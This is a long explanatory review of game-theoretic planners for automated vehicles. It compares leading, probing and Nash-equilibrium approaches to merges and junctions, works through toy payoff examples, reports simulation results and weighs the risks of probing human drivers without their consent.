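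If she is looking at her phone, $h$ is 0 whatever the vehicle does. A push of 1.6 then scores −2.72, against −2 for a push of 1. The larger push scores 0.45 more than the smaller one if she responds and 0.72 less if she doesn't, so it is the better of the two only if she responds more than about 62% of the time. The planner never makes this comparison, because it treats her response as certain. In the merge game, it would likewise set the probability that she yields to 1 and go.

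A driver who does see the vehicle needs time to react. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* describes the model of the follower as the main burden of leader–follower planning, and lists her response delay among the things the model must capture. In a queue moving at 5 m/s, a driver who takes one second to react travels a car's length before she starts to slow down.

The method also assumes that the human driver does not try to influence the vehicle back. Suppose that in the push example she does, expecting the vehicle to adapt to her. She would slow by only 0.4, and if the vehicle pushed by 1.2 as she expected, her reward would be −0.8 instead of −1.28. If the vehicle instead acts as leader and pushes by 1.6, each of them ends up with −1.6, which is worse for both than following would have been. Sadigh accepts that the human model would fail in adversarial encounters but defends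 it as good enough for day-to-day driving.

Replanning undermines the leader's advantage, which comes from commitment, because a vehicle that replans ten times a second is not committed to anything. Once the driver has slowed by 0.8 in response to a planned push of 1.6, the vehicle's best push drops to 1.4, which raises its reward from −0.80 to −0.72. A driver who foresaw this would slow down less, and if the two kept adjusting to each other, they would settle at the Nash equilibrium, somewhere between the pushes of 1 and 1.6. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) links this property to the finding that a leader with a correct model of the follower's response may still not arrive at its best strategy. This often happened in the paper's simulations, in which the leader learned the follower's response as it went along.

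These assumptions make the planner most reliable when the manoeuvre is short, the vehicle is in plain view, and the other driver has little to gain from contesting it. They don't make the predict-then-plan forecast of $h = 0$ any more accurate.

### Adding a longer view

A short planning horizon helps to justify the assumption that the human driver can foresee the vehicle's plan, but it also keeps the planner from counting later benefits. For example, pulling out from behind a slow car may leave the vehicle worse off in the first second but better off over the next five, so a planner that looks only one or two seconds ahead may never pull out.

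Jaime Fisac and colleagues, Sadigh and Dragan among them, dealt with this in their hierarchical game-theoretic planner by adding a strategic layer above the original one. The strategic layer covers a longer period with a much cruder model of the two cars. It divides their positions and speeds into a grid and works backwards from the end of the period, computing for each state $x$ and step $k$

$$V_k(x) = \max_{a_R}\big[\,r_R(x, a_R, a_H^*) + V_{k+1}(x')\,\big].$$

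Here $r_R$ is the vehicle's reward for one step, $a_R$ its action, $a_H^*$ her predicted response to that action, and $x'$ the state that follows. The value $V$ measures how good a state is for the vehicle in the longer run, given how she is likely to react from there. The tactical layer is a short-horizon planner with an accurate model of the car's motion. It maximises $R_R + V(x^N)$, its ordinary reward plus the strategic value of the state in which its plan ends. It can therefore accept a lower reward now to reach a state from which she will probably make room.

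In the strategic layer, the human driver responds to the vehicle's action at each step, so she no longer has to foresee a whole plan. The vehicle still commits and she responds, and *MAEAD* classifies the method that way. Planning this way takes more computation. A grid with four quantities and twenty values for each has 160,000 points, and adding a car with two more quantities raises the number to 64 million.

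### Influence as a constraint

Chari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal Control Framework for Influencing Human Driving Behavior in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, dropped the game and wrote the desired effect as a condition that the vehicle must bring about. If the human's speed $v_H$ should come down to some limit $v_{\max}$, the condition is $\psi = v_{\max} - v_H \ge 0$. The planner then borrows a tool from safety engineering, the control barrier function, which in its simplest form requires

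$$\dot\psi + p\,\psi \ge 0, \qquad p > 0.$$

Suppose she is driving 5 m/s too fast and $p$ is 0.2 per second. Then $\psi$ is −5, and the inequality requires her to decelerate at 1 m/s² or more at first, and less as she approaches the limit. The idea came from work on robot dogs that keep simulated sheep out of a protected zone.

The vehicle can't apply her brakes, so the planner needs a link between its own acceleration and hers. It uses the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how people follow the car in front:

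$$a_H = a^{\max}\left[1 - \left(\frac{v_H}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

The human driver accelerates towards her preferred speed $v_0$ and eases off as the distance $s$ to the car ahead falls towards her preferred distance $s^*$, which grows when she is closing in. Because her acceleration depends on the speed of the car ahead, differentiating the inequality once more brings in that car's acceleration. This gives the planner a linear constraint on the automated vehicle's actions, and it picks the gentlest action that satisfies the constraint.

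The paper's opening example is an automated vehicle with a tailgater. In the model, a driver changes lanes if she has 10 metres clear in front and behind in the next lane and the car ahead there is at least 3 m/s faster than she is. If the next lane is moving at 30 m/s, the vehicle can prompt her to change lanes by slowing her below 27 m/s. In another of the nine simulated scenarios, two automated vehicles adjust their speeds, and therefore the speeds of the human drivers behind them, until one of those drivers has room to change lanes in front of the other.

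Chari and colleagues count the mathematical guarantees of barrier functions as an advantage over game-theoretic planners. The guarantees hold for the simulated drivers, whose exact parameters the planner has. They also require that at least one permitted acceleration satisfies every constraint at once, which the paper assumes. The model does not include tailgaters who respond to being slowed by driving even closer.

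### Persuading a driver to change role

The planners described so far influence what a driver does over the next few seconds. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a more recent line of work in which robots infer and try to influence people's broader strategies. The planner that He and colleagues built applies a similar idea to a crossroads where whoever reaches the line first has priority.

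Each driver in their model is either a follower or a leader. A follower picks the speed profile with the best worst-case outcome across everything the other car might do, and so tends to give way. A leader assumes that the other driver is a follower and goes ahead. Both drivers may start as leaders, but each watches the other's motion, uses Bayes' rule to update an estimate of the other's role, and may switch to the role that complements it. A human switches with probability $p_a$ when the other car's behaviour calls for it.

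The planner splits its five-second horizon into two parts. In the first part, the human driver keeps her current role, which the vehicle can only estimate. She then reconsiders her role based on what the vehicle has just done. She has two possible roles in each part, so the planner considers four possible futures. It can choose the vehicle's initial motion to influence her decision. For example, speeding up early makes the vehicle look like a leader. The planner accepts a plan only if the estimated chance of violating the safety distance is at most 2%.

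When the simulated driver started as a leader, the vehicle never reached the line first in 1,000 runs using the role model without persuasion. With persuasion, it reached the line first in 87.8% of runs. He and colleagues then gave the planner wrong values of $p_a$, again with a driver who started as a leader.

| Real chance of switching | Chance the planner assumed | Vehicle reached the line first |
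|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 82.9% |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% |

Overestimating the driver's willingness to switch did the vehicle little harm, probably because she keeps reconsidering. If she has a 0.3 probability of switching at each opportunity, there is an 83% chance that she has switched after five. When the planner slightly underestimated her willingness, the vehicle gave way every time, because a 5% chance that she would stay a leader exceeded the 2% risk the planner was allowed to take. With the correct value, the vehicle went first in most runs. As in the merge game, a vehicle that can make her more likely to yield must still estimate that chance as very high before it goes.

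No run ended in a collision, even when the planner was overconfident. However, the simulated driver chose her speed using the same role model that the planner used to predict her, and only $p_a$ was ever wrong. A real driver may not notice that the vehicle has sped up, or may resent it and speed up too. He et al. list tests with human drivers among their next steps.

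## The case for probing to learn what a driver will do

An automated vehicle that tries to lead a human driver needs to know how willing that driver is to change role. The planner that He and colleagues built always gave way if it slightly underestimated this willingness, and nobody can judge it just by looking at a passing car. Advocates of probing propose that the vehicle make a small movement, partly to see how the driver reacts, and decide what to do after seeing the reaction.

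### Why watching teaches so little

One driver in the slow lane might brake to let an automated vehicle merge from the ramp, while another might close the gap to keep it out. Neither has a reason to react while the vehicle stays on the ramp, so they look the same no matter how long it observes them.

Wang, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents*, simulated a driver who wants to travel at 25 m/s but is stuck behind an automated vehicle doing 20. After 50 seconds of watching, the vehicle estimated her preferred speed at 19.86 m/s, and more watching only made this wrong estimate more certain. A vehicle that alternated five seconds of watching with five of probing estimated 23.56 m/s. In a second scenario, the vehicle had to open a gap in the next lane for the driver to move into. It estimated that she wanted a gap of about 109 metres when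 it only watched, and about 48 metres when it probed. The average gap in recorded traffic at that speed is about 42 metres. With the smaller estimate, the vehicle didn't have to slow down as much, and the surrounding cars accelerated and braked 38% less.

### What a probe is worth

The merge game puts a price on this knowledge. Suppose that four drivers in five are yielders, who will make room, and the fifth is a holder, who won't. The vehicle cannot tell which kind is beside it. At these odds, as before, going blind is worth −1.6 on average and waiting 0.2. If the vehicle finds out the driver's type first, it goes only for yielders and averages

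$$0.8(3) + 0.2(1) = 2.6.$$

If the vehicle doesn't know the driver's type, its best option is to wait, so a probe is worth up to 2.6 − 0.2 = 2.4 points. A contingency plan also yields 2.6 here if the driver shows her type before the vehicle has to commit, and a probe is a way to make her show it.

The 2.4 is an upper limit because the vehicle can misread her response to a probe. A holder may slow down because the queue ahead has slowed, and so look like a yielder. If 90% of yielders make room for the probe and 5% of holders seem to, the average payoff drops from 2.6 to 2.15, which is still good. But those figures use a crash payoff of −20. With a crash payoff of −2,000, the vehicle needs to be 99.85% sure that she will yield before it merges. This probe leaves it at most 98.6% sure, so it waits however she responds, and the probe is useless. The probe would help only if no more than about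 one holder in 185 looked like a yielder. A vehicle that can still back out after it starts to merge doesn't need to be nearly as sure.

### Rewarding the planner for what it learns

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, made probing something that a planner can compute. Their planner keeps a belief $b(\varphi)$, which is a probability for each internal state $\varphi$ that the driver might be in. In the experiments there were two, attentive and distracted. Each time she acts, the planner updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

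$$b_{t+1}(\varphi) \propto b_t(\varphi)\,P(u_H \mid x_t, u_R, \varphi)$$

The last factor depends on the vehicle's own action $u_R$, so the vehicle can choose how much the driver's next action will reveal about her state. In an invented example, the vehicle initially believes she is equally likely to be attentive or distracted. If the vehicle keeps to its lane, an attentive driver holds her speed 95% of the time and a distracted one 97%. Seeing her hold her speed lowers the probability that she is attentive from 50% to 49.5%. If the vehicle nudges towards her, an attentive driver slows down 90% of the time and a distracted one 10%. Seeing her slow down raises the probability that she is attentive from 50% to 90%.

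To make the planner prefer the nudge, Sadigh and colleagues reward it for reducing entropy, a measure of how undecided a belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_\varphi b(\varphi)\log b(\varphi), \qquad r_R = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}$$

With two possible states, entropy ranges from zero bits when one state is certain to one bit when both are equally likely. In the example, keeping to the lane reduces entropy by 0.002 bits on average, and the nudge reduces it by 0.53 bits. The term $r_{\text{goal}}$ is the ordinary driving reward, including the penalty for collisions. If its weight $\lambda$ is small, the vehicle probes even when that makes its driving worse, and if $\lambda$ is large, it hardly probes. The researchers set the weight by experiment.

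The planner predicts the driver's reactions as the leader–follower planner does, but with a separate reward function for each driver state. (Some newer planners get the reactions from a generative model of traffic.) Sadigh and colleagues learned one reward function from simulator driving and made the distracted version by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions. This is only a rough approximation, because a driver on her phone wants to avoid a crash as much as other people do but notices hazards late.

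The planner produced three probes that a programmer would otherwise have had to write by hand. On a highway, the vehicle nudged into the lane of the driver beside it. When the driver was behind it in the same lane, it braked. At a junction, it inched forward. In each case, an attentive driver should react and a distracted one should carry on. But some attentive drivers speed up when a vehicle nudges in, and the vehicle should especially avoid merging in front of them. Detecting that a driver is attentive is therefore not enough to predict whether she will yield.

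### Eight drivers and a phone game

Eight people aged 21 to 26, two women and six men, drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone, and met both a vehicle that probed and one that only watched. The vehicles' estimated probability that the driver was attentive averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, but those averages pool the two vehicles and so do not measure what probing added. Compared with the watching vehicle, the probing vehicle estimated a higher probability when the driver was attentive and a lower one when the driver was distracted. All the differences had $p < 0.0001$.

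The eight-person study shows that probing can make attentive and inattentive drivers react differently. Attentive drivers kept a larger distance from a vehicle that nudged in or braked, and at the junction they tended to slow down and not cross. These differences were not clearly visible when the vehicle only watched.

Eight drivers are far too few to show how often a probe misleads. Even if the vehicle had read all eight correctly, the true rate of misreading could be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence. To show a rate below one in 185, the vehicle would have to read about 550 drivers without error. The tiny $p$-values don't change this, since they again come from repeated measurements of the same few people. The two conditions were also extremes, and the vehicle never had to rely on what it had learned to merge. Sadigh and colleagues say that estimating a driver's state is not the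 end goal and that trading it off against driving remains a challenge.

They also did not test whether people accept being probed, and they warn that people may not always react well. Their method assumes that the driver's state stays fixed, but they note that a probe might make a defensive driver more aggressive. In the merge game, if one yielder in ten opens a gap for the probe and then closes it as the vehicle moves in, the 2.6 points drop to 0.76, even with a crash payoff of only −20.

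### Probing without a bonus

The weight $\lambda$ is hard to set because entropy is only loosely related to what the vehicle needs. The table compares the two for a perfect probe in the merge game.

| Chance that she is a yielder | Entropy the probe removes | Points the probe is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 bits | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 bits | 2.40 |
| 0.875 | 0.54 bits | 2.63 |
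| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.21 |

An entropy reward for probing is the same at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, although the probe is worth four times as much at 0.8. The reward is highest at 0.5, but the probe is worth most at 0.875, where going and waiting are equally good.

Dual control does away with the bonus. The name goes back to A. A. Feldbaum in 1960, and the idea is that an action both moves the system and reveals something about it. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, apply it to driving by making the belief part of the state that the planner looks ahead from:

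$$V_k(x, b) = \min_{u_R}\Big\{\ell(x, u_R) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(x', b')\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the cost of one step, and $x'$ and $b'$ are the positions and the belief after the driver has reacted. A movement that will reveal her type makes $b'$ more certain, which lets the vehicle choose better afterward, so the movement's expected cost is already lower. The calculation that gave 2.6 for finding out first works the same way. A vehicle using an exact solution would probe only as far as probing improved its expected result. At 0.99 in the table, it would skip any probe that lost it more than 0.21 points through delay or risk.

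Nobody can compute the exact solution for realistic traffic, so Hu and Fisac approximate it with a tree of sampled futures. The planner updates its belief along the branches for the first few steps, then stops branching and plans the remaining steps using the belief it would have reached by then. It accounts for how the vehicle's movements affect how soon the planner can tell the branches apart, which a passive contingency planner does not. In one simulated run, a planner that did not probe stayed behind a driver who would have made room for it until the ten-second run ended, while the dual-control planner overtook her in six seconds.

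However, the planner collided in up to 15% of runs with its least cautious settings. In *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023) added an override that takes control when a collision is imminent. They also had the planner predict when the override would activate, so it could avoid probes that would trigger it. There were no collisions in 50 simulated runs of overtaking and 50 of crossing a junction with a pedestrian. The cost was 19% lower for overtaking and 25% lower for the junction than with the safest settings of the planner without an override.

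The dual-control planner also beat a planner with an entropy bonus in both scenarios. On 50 drives replayed from Waymo's recordings, its lead over that planner was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.123$), but it still beat one that did not probe ($p = 0.003$). A replayed driver follows her recorded path whatever the vehicle does, so she can't respond to a probe. The evidence for dropping the bonus therefore comes from simulated drivers.

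### Capping the risk

Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, keep the entropy term and limit what a probe may risk. Their stated aim is to probe when uncertainty about a driver threatens safety. The formula has no switch for this. At every step the planner minimises, in outline,

$$\lambda_H\,\mathbb{E}[H(b_{t+1})] + D_{\text{KL}}(\text{predicted motion} \,\|\, \text{target motion}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha \le \bar J,$$

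and the first term matters less as the belief settles. (The paper prints that term with a minus sign, which would reward uncertainty, but describes the version given here.) The second term measures how far the vehicle's predicted motion is from a pattern that the designers consider safe and cooperative. The belief covers both what the driver intends and how she might do it, since a driver who means to yield can ease off or brake suddenly. The constraint uses conditional value at risk. With the settings that worked best, the planner simulates 100 futures for each way that she might behave, and the average cost of the worst five must stay below the cap $\bar J$.

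Each planner in the comparison drove 500 simulated merges and 500 crossings at a junction without signals.

| Planner | Merges completed safely | Time to merge | Gap kept when merging | Crossings completed safely | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with a risk cap | 96% | 2.03 s | 7.60 m | 94% | 4.14 s |
| Probing with several forecasts per driver | 92% | 5.25 s | 8.10 m | 88% | 6.80 s |
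| Risk limits without probing | 87% | 4.72 s | 9.84 m | 84% | 5.78 s |
| Probing as in Wang and colleagues | 82% | 6.80 s | 9.54 m | 78% | 8.02 s |

The planner in the last row probed and still did worse than the one that only limited its risk, which weakens a simple case for probing. The new planner's advantage must come from combining probing with limits on risk, and some of its speed comes from driving closer to other cars, which Chakravarty and colleagues say is deliberate. It still failed in 20 merges and 30 crossings. They mention crashes and unfinished manoeuvres in dense, very fast traffic, where the vehicle had little opportunity to probe. The simulated drivers also reacted predictably to each probe, and real drivers may not.

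### Probing without a push

A vehicle may be able to learn a driver's type without getting in her way. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* looks for "critical decision points", situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. It scores a situation $s$ by

$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

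where $\pi_i$ gives the likely next actions of someone with goal $i$, and $D$ measures how much two such forecasts differ. The robot plans a few moves ahead to bring the person to a high-scoring situation while still advancing the task.

In simulation, a robot and a cook took turns to prepare one of 30 dishes, and only the cook knew which. The robot did jobs that many recipes share, such as fetching water, and left the cook to take the steps that would reveal the dish. A dish takes 18.7 steps on average, and the pair needed 0.70 extra. With the 2016 entropy method they needed 7.02 extra, because the robot tried to narrow down the dish at once and took actions that the dish didn't call for. The simulated cooks made no mistakes and never changed their minds. In the trials with a physical robot, one of the researchers played the cook.

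A merging vehicle could try something similar by drawing level with a gap, matching its speed and indicating while staying in its own lane. A driver willing to yield might then slow down, while one who wasn't might close the gap, and neither would have to avoid the merging vehicle. The study did not involve driving, so this is an extrapolation.

### Who bears the risk of a probe

The driver has not agreed to be tested. If a vehicle brakes to find out whether the driver behind is paying attention, she is in most danger when she is distracted. In the 2016 study, the vehicle braked less for distracted drivers and moved back to its own lane after nudging towards them, but it had to probe them first to detect that they were distracted.

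Supporters can answer that people nudge and inch forward all the time, and that a vehicle that merges without probing puts the driver at greater risk. In the merge game it would hit one driver in five. This is a good argument against merging without probing, but the vehicle could also wait. Suppose yielders keep their speed when the vehicle stays on the ramp, as many real drivers would. Waiting then gives the vehicle 1 point and the driver 3. With a perfect probe the vehicle averages 2.6 points and the driver averages 0.8(1) + 0.2(3) = 1.4. Compared with waiting, the vehicle gains 1.6 points and the driver loses 1.6, not counting the danger of the probe itself.

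A risk cap deals with part of the danger. Chakravarty and colleagues apply theirs separately to each kind of behaviour that the planner considers at all likely, so averaging does not hide a small chance that the driver is aggressive. But 100 simulated futures are too few to reveal rare crashes. If a probe causes a crash once in 2,000 times, which would be intolerable in a large fleet, 95% of batches of 100 contain no crash, and the worst five futures may look harmless. The planner also works out a separate control for each behaviour and applies their average, weighted by probability. If it would be safe to pass either well ahead of the driver or well behind her, the average of the two could lead to a collision. And although Chakravarty and colleagues write of staying within human risk tolerance, the designer chooses the cap without asking the drivers.

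A better safeguard is to allow only probes that the vehicle can undo without the driver's help. The override that Hu and colleagues use is closer to this, because it does not depend on how likely a bad reaction is. The safeguard doesn't restore the 1.6 points or settle whether people may be tested without their consent, but it does keep a driver who fails to react out of danger. It could allow a slow nudge towards the lane line, or inching into a junction if the vehicle stops short of the driver's path. It could allow braking in front of a driver to see whether she is looking only if she has enough room to be safe when she isn't.

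## The case for treating other drivers as equals rather than followers

A planner that leads or probes assumes that the vehicle moves and the human driver responds, but the driver may be trying to lead too. For example, a driver in the slow lane may close her gap to make the vehicle drop back. Recorded traffic doesn't settle which of them leads. In the merges that Li, Nie and colleagues timed, the two vehicles changed speed almost together in about half of all cases.

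Critics of leading want a planner that gives neither side the first move. It looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans $(u_R^*, u_H^*)$ in which each plan is the best reply to the other:

$$R_R(u_R^*, u_H^*) \ge R_R(u_R, u_H^*), \qquad R_H(u_R^*, u_H^*) \ge R_H(u_R^*, u_H)$$

for every other plan $u_R$ or $u_H$. A leader that considers pushing harder counts on the driver to slow down more. A Nash planner holds her plan fixed when it considers a change of its own. Predict-then-plan does that too, but its forecast ignores the vehicle, whereas her plan at equilibrium is already a reply to what the vehicle will do.

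### Three solutions to the push example

In the push example, the driver's best reply to a push of $u$ is still $h = -u/2$. The vehicle now treats $h$ as fixed, so its reward is highest where $-2(u-2) - 2(u+h) = 0$, which gives $u = 1 - h/2$. Both conditions hold only when $u = 1 + u/4$, so $u = 4/3$ and $h = -2/3$.

| Planner | Push $u$ | Her change of speed $h$ | Vehicle's reward | Her reward |
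|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores her reaction | 1.00 | −0.50 | −1.25 | −0.50 |
| Nash | 1.33 | −0.67 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Leads | 1.60 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −1.28 |

From the first row to the second, the vehicle gains 0.36 and the driver loses 0.39. From the second to the third, the vehicle gains only 0.09 more and the driver loses another 0.39. With the Nash planner, the vehicle therefore gets four fifths of what it would gain by leading, and the driver loses half as much as she would if it led.

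The rewards in the middle row are equal because this example is symmetric. A Nash equilibrium treats the players alike in the calculation, but it can still favour one of them, as both stable outcomes of the merge game do. It may also leave both players worse off than another pair of actions would. In this example, if the vehicle pushed by 1.2 and the human driver slowed by 0.8, each would get −0.80 instead of −0.89. That pair is not an equilibrium, because if the driver slows by 0.8, the vehicle does better by pushing 1.4.

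### Too many equilibria

The merge game has two stable outcomes, go/yield and wait/hold, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to prefer either. Suppose the vehicle's planner selects go/yield while the driver expects wait/hold. The vehicle goes, the driver holds, and they crash, even though each followed an equilibrium strategy, because the strategies came from different equilibria.

In a third equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The vehicle is indifferent between going and waiting when she yields with probability 7/8, the threshold found earlier. If the vehicle goes with probability $q$, yielding is worth $q$ to her and holding is worth $3 - 23q$, so she is indifferent at $q = 1/8$. Neither then gives way in 1 encounter out of 64 (1.6%), and they crash. In 77% of encounters, both defer. Each side averages 0.125 points, less than the 1 point it would get by letting the other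 pass. With a crash payoff of −2,000, the crash rate drops to about one in 446,000, but both sides defer 99.7% of the time, so the freezing robot problem now affects both drivers.

More road users make the choice harder. In *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) simulated players crossing an open space. With two players, they found two kinds of equilibrium, and whoever passed first did slightly better. With three, they found eight. All three players did best in the two where everyone circled the middle in the same direction, as on a roundabout. In the other six, the players passed one after another, with one equilibrium for each possible order.

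Players can avoid the problem by agreeing on a rule beforehand. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017) calls such agreements "rules of the road" and uses one that picks the equilibrium with the largest payoff for the leader. This rule gives the leader back the advantage that the Nash planner was supposed to remove. On public roads, right-of-way law could determine the equilibrium instead.

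### How software finds an equilibrium

The simplest method is iterated best response. The software improves one side's plan while holding the other's fixed, then swaps, and repeats until neither plan changes. In the push example, if the software first assumes the driver keeps her speed, the vehicle's push goes from 1 to 1.25 to 1.31, approaching 4/3. A predict-then-plan vehicle in effect stops after the first step.

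The method can also fail to settle. Fieni, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory in Formula 1*, cite oscillation as a reason to avoid the method in large problems. In the merge game, if both sides start by pressing on and revise their choices at the same time, both switch to deferring, then both switch back, and so on indefinitely. If they take turns, the process stops at once, but the side that revises first gives way.

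In some games, called potential games, the software can skip the turn-taking. These games have a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's own reward whenever that player alone changes plan. For the push example it is

$$P(u,h) = -(u-2)^2 - h^2 - (u+h)^2,$$

which includes each side's private costs and counts the shared tightness once. At the highest point of $P$ neither side can gain by moving alone, so that point is an equilibrium, here $u = 4/3$ and $h = -2/3$. The merge game has such a function too, but go/yield and wait/hold tie for its highest value. The software finds both and still has no reason to pick one.

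*ALGAMES* (Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester, 2019) presents a solver for cars with realistic steering and hard limits on how close they may come to each other. If a car's plan is the best available, no small change to it can improve that car's objective, so the slope of the objective is zero. The solver combines this condition for every car with the equations of motion and solves them all together by Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces curved equations with straight-line approximations. It then raises the penalty for breaking the distance limits and solves again, repeating until the plans respect the limits. The penalty is the same for all the cars, so the method assumes that they share responsibility for avoiding a collision.

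Solving a three-car merge from scratch took 89 milliseconds on average, and a four-car merge took 860. The solver succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 three-car merges with slightly different starting positions. When it replanned from its previous solution, it could update a three-car plan 69 times a second. Frequent replanning also made up for some errors in the model. In one simulation, a pedestrian ignored the cars and walked more slowly than in the planner's model, and the vehicle slowed down and moved aside for her.

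Le Cleac'h and his colleagues chose Nash equilibria partly because solving for a leader instead produced behaviour they call "overly aggressive". In their example, a slow car with the leader's role cuts in front of a fast one, which has to brake. This happens because each car's cost depends only on its own motion, and avoiding a collision is a separate constraint that the follower can always satisfy by getting out of the way. The leader therefore plans as if the road were empty. The plans were also open-loop, which means they fix every movement in advance with no provision for what the follower does. A leader whose own cost rises in a tight situation, as in the push example, holds back more. The result is a good warning about one formulation, but a single example cannot show that leaders are too aggressive in general.

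The solver doesn't remove the problem of choosing among equilibria either. When there are many, the one it returns depends on its starting guess and a numerical adjustment that favours solutions with small values, both of which are unrelated to what the other driver is planning.

### What a leader gains by committing

In game theory, a leader that can commit to a strategy does at least as well as it would at a Nash equilibrium. It could commit to its own part of that equilibrium, and the follower's best reply would then be her part, giving the leader its Nash reward. The leader would choose a different commitment only if it did at least as well.

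This argument requires the follower to know what the leader has committed to and to play her best reply. If several replies are equally good for her, she must choose one that suits the leader. The planner must also find the best commitment, and a solver that searches only near its starting point may miss it. Fieni and colleagues found that such a search can leave the leader worse off than at the Nash equilibrium, so they solve the Nash game first and rule out any leader solution that is worse for the leader than the Nash solution.

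Other drivers rarely know a vehicle's strategy. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) examines games in which the follower has to infer the leader's strategy from earlier encounters. In some of them, a strategy loses much of its value because the follower has to infer it, even though it would be nearly optimal if she already knew it. A vehicle may then do better with a strategy that is easier to infer, even if it would be worse against a driver who already knew it.

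The result also doesn't guarantee that the follower gains, and in the push example she loses. In the merge game, both sides do better than in the random equilibrium if the vehicle visibly commits to going, which raises its own payoff from 0.125 to 3 and hers from 0.125 to 1. Leading is therefore easiest to defend when two drivers would otherwise hesitate. If they would have reached a reasonable compromise anyway, leading mostly benefits one at the other's expense.

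Simulations by Hang, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Driving*, support planning as the leader. In a highway merge with weights for a normal driving style, leading reduced the automated vehicle's costs for safety, comfort and travel time by 20 to 22% compared with Nash. The leader also merged more cautiously than the Nash vehicle, changing lanes 0.3 seconds later and into a slightly larger gap. But Hang and colleagues report costs only for the automated vehicle, so we can't tell from their tables whether leading made the other driver worse off. In the push example, leading cuts the automated vehicle's cost by 10% but raises the other driver's by 44%.

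### Inferring who is leading

A vehicle can watch how the other driver behaves and adapt, so it does not have to decide in advance who leads or which equilibrium to play.

Peters and colleagues have the planner solve the game from 50 random starting points to find a set of possible equilibria. At each step, it compares the positions each equilibrium predicts with the observed positions, and gives more weight to the equilibria that predicted well. The vehicle then plays its own part in the most likely one. In 100 simulated three-way encounters, all three participants did better on their own objectives than when the vehicle picked an equilibrium at random and kept to it.

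That is a weak comparison, and the simulated people were unusually cooperative because they had already agreed on an equilibrium and followed it closely. Peters and colleagues accept that real people would not do this. With five players, a planning step took 3.2 seconds on average, far too long for a merge. The method also treats the vehicle and the humans less equally than it set out to, since it deliberately lets the humans choose and has the vehicle follow. If the driver on the main lane is waiting to see what the vehicle does, neither has made a choice that the other can follow.

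Other planners infer whether a driver is a leader, who proceeds, or a follower, who yields. The planner in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* predicts what each would do with a neural network trained to imitate the solution of the leader-follower game, which is faster than solving the game while driving. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) explains that followers in these models plan for the worst case because they cannot see and respond to the leader's action at the instant it happens. In the merge game, a cautious follower yields if it is the human driver and waits if it is the automated vehicle.

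The planner that He and colleagues built estimates whether the other driver is a leader or a follower by comparing the car's position with the position expected for each role. Suppose a leader would now be 10 metres along and a follower 9, with a typical error of half a metre, and the planner starts with even odds. If it measures the car at 9.8 metres, the probability that the driver is a leader rises to 77%. A second observation like that raises it to 92%.

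Underestimating how readily the human driver will change role worsens the vehicle's results even when she starts as a follower. In that case, the vehicle reached the line first in 96.4% of runs when it correctly put her chance of switching at 1, but in only 1.2% when it put the chance at 0.7, because it gave way to a driver who was ready to give way to it. The planner also assumes at the start of each cycle that she has no idea which role the vehicle is playing, so it ignores what she has already learned from the vehicle's earlier driving.

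### Two leaders at a junction

Both vehicles may infer the wrong roles, or two manufacturers may each program their vehicles to lead. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* tested this with two one-tenth-scale cars on crossing paths. Each car's controller planned 1.5 seconds ahead and updated its decision 100 times a second.

| Controllers | Starting distances | What the cars did |
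|---|---|---|
| Both Nash | Equal | Both stopped and stayed stopped |
| Both Nash | 1.2 m and 1.0 m | Passed in turn |
| One leader, one follower | Equal | Leader went first |
| Both leaders | Equal | Collided |
| Both followers | Equal | Both yielded |

These outcomes are close to what the merge game predicts. Two leaders crash, and two followers both defer. Two Nash planners have no reason to choose one order over the other until a difference of 20 centimetres gives them one. The Nash controllers, which use the potential-game method, may have stopped because of a tie. If each car's software keeps the first of two tied solutions it tries, each car can end up with the solution in which it brakes.

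The two leaders almost certainly collided in computer simulation as well as on the real cars. The paper reports that one of the simulated leaders yielded, but its figures put the centres of the two cars within 2.3 centimetres of each other, far less than the length of a car at that scale. It attributes the real collision to errors in the cars' estimates of position and speed. Those errors may have added to the danger, but the conflicting roles look dangerous even without them.

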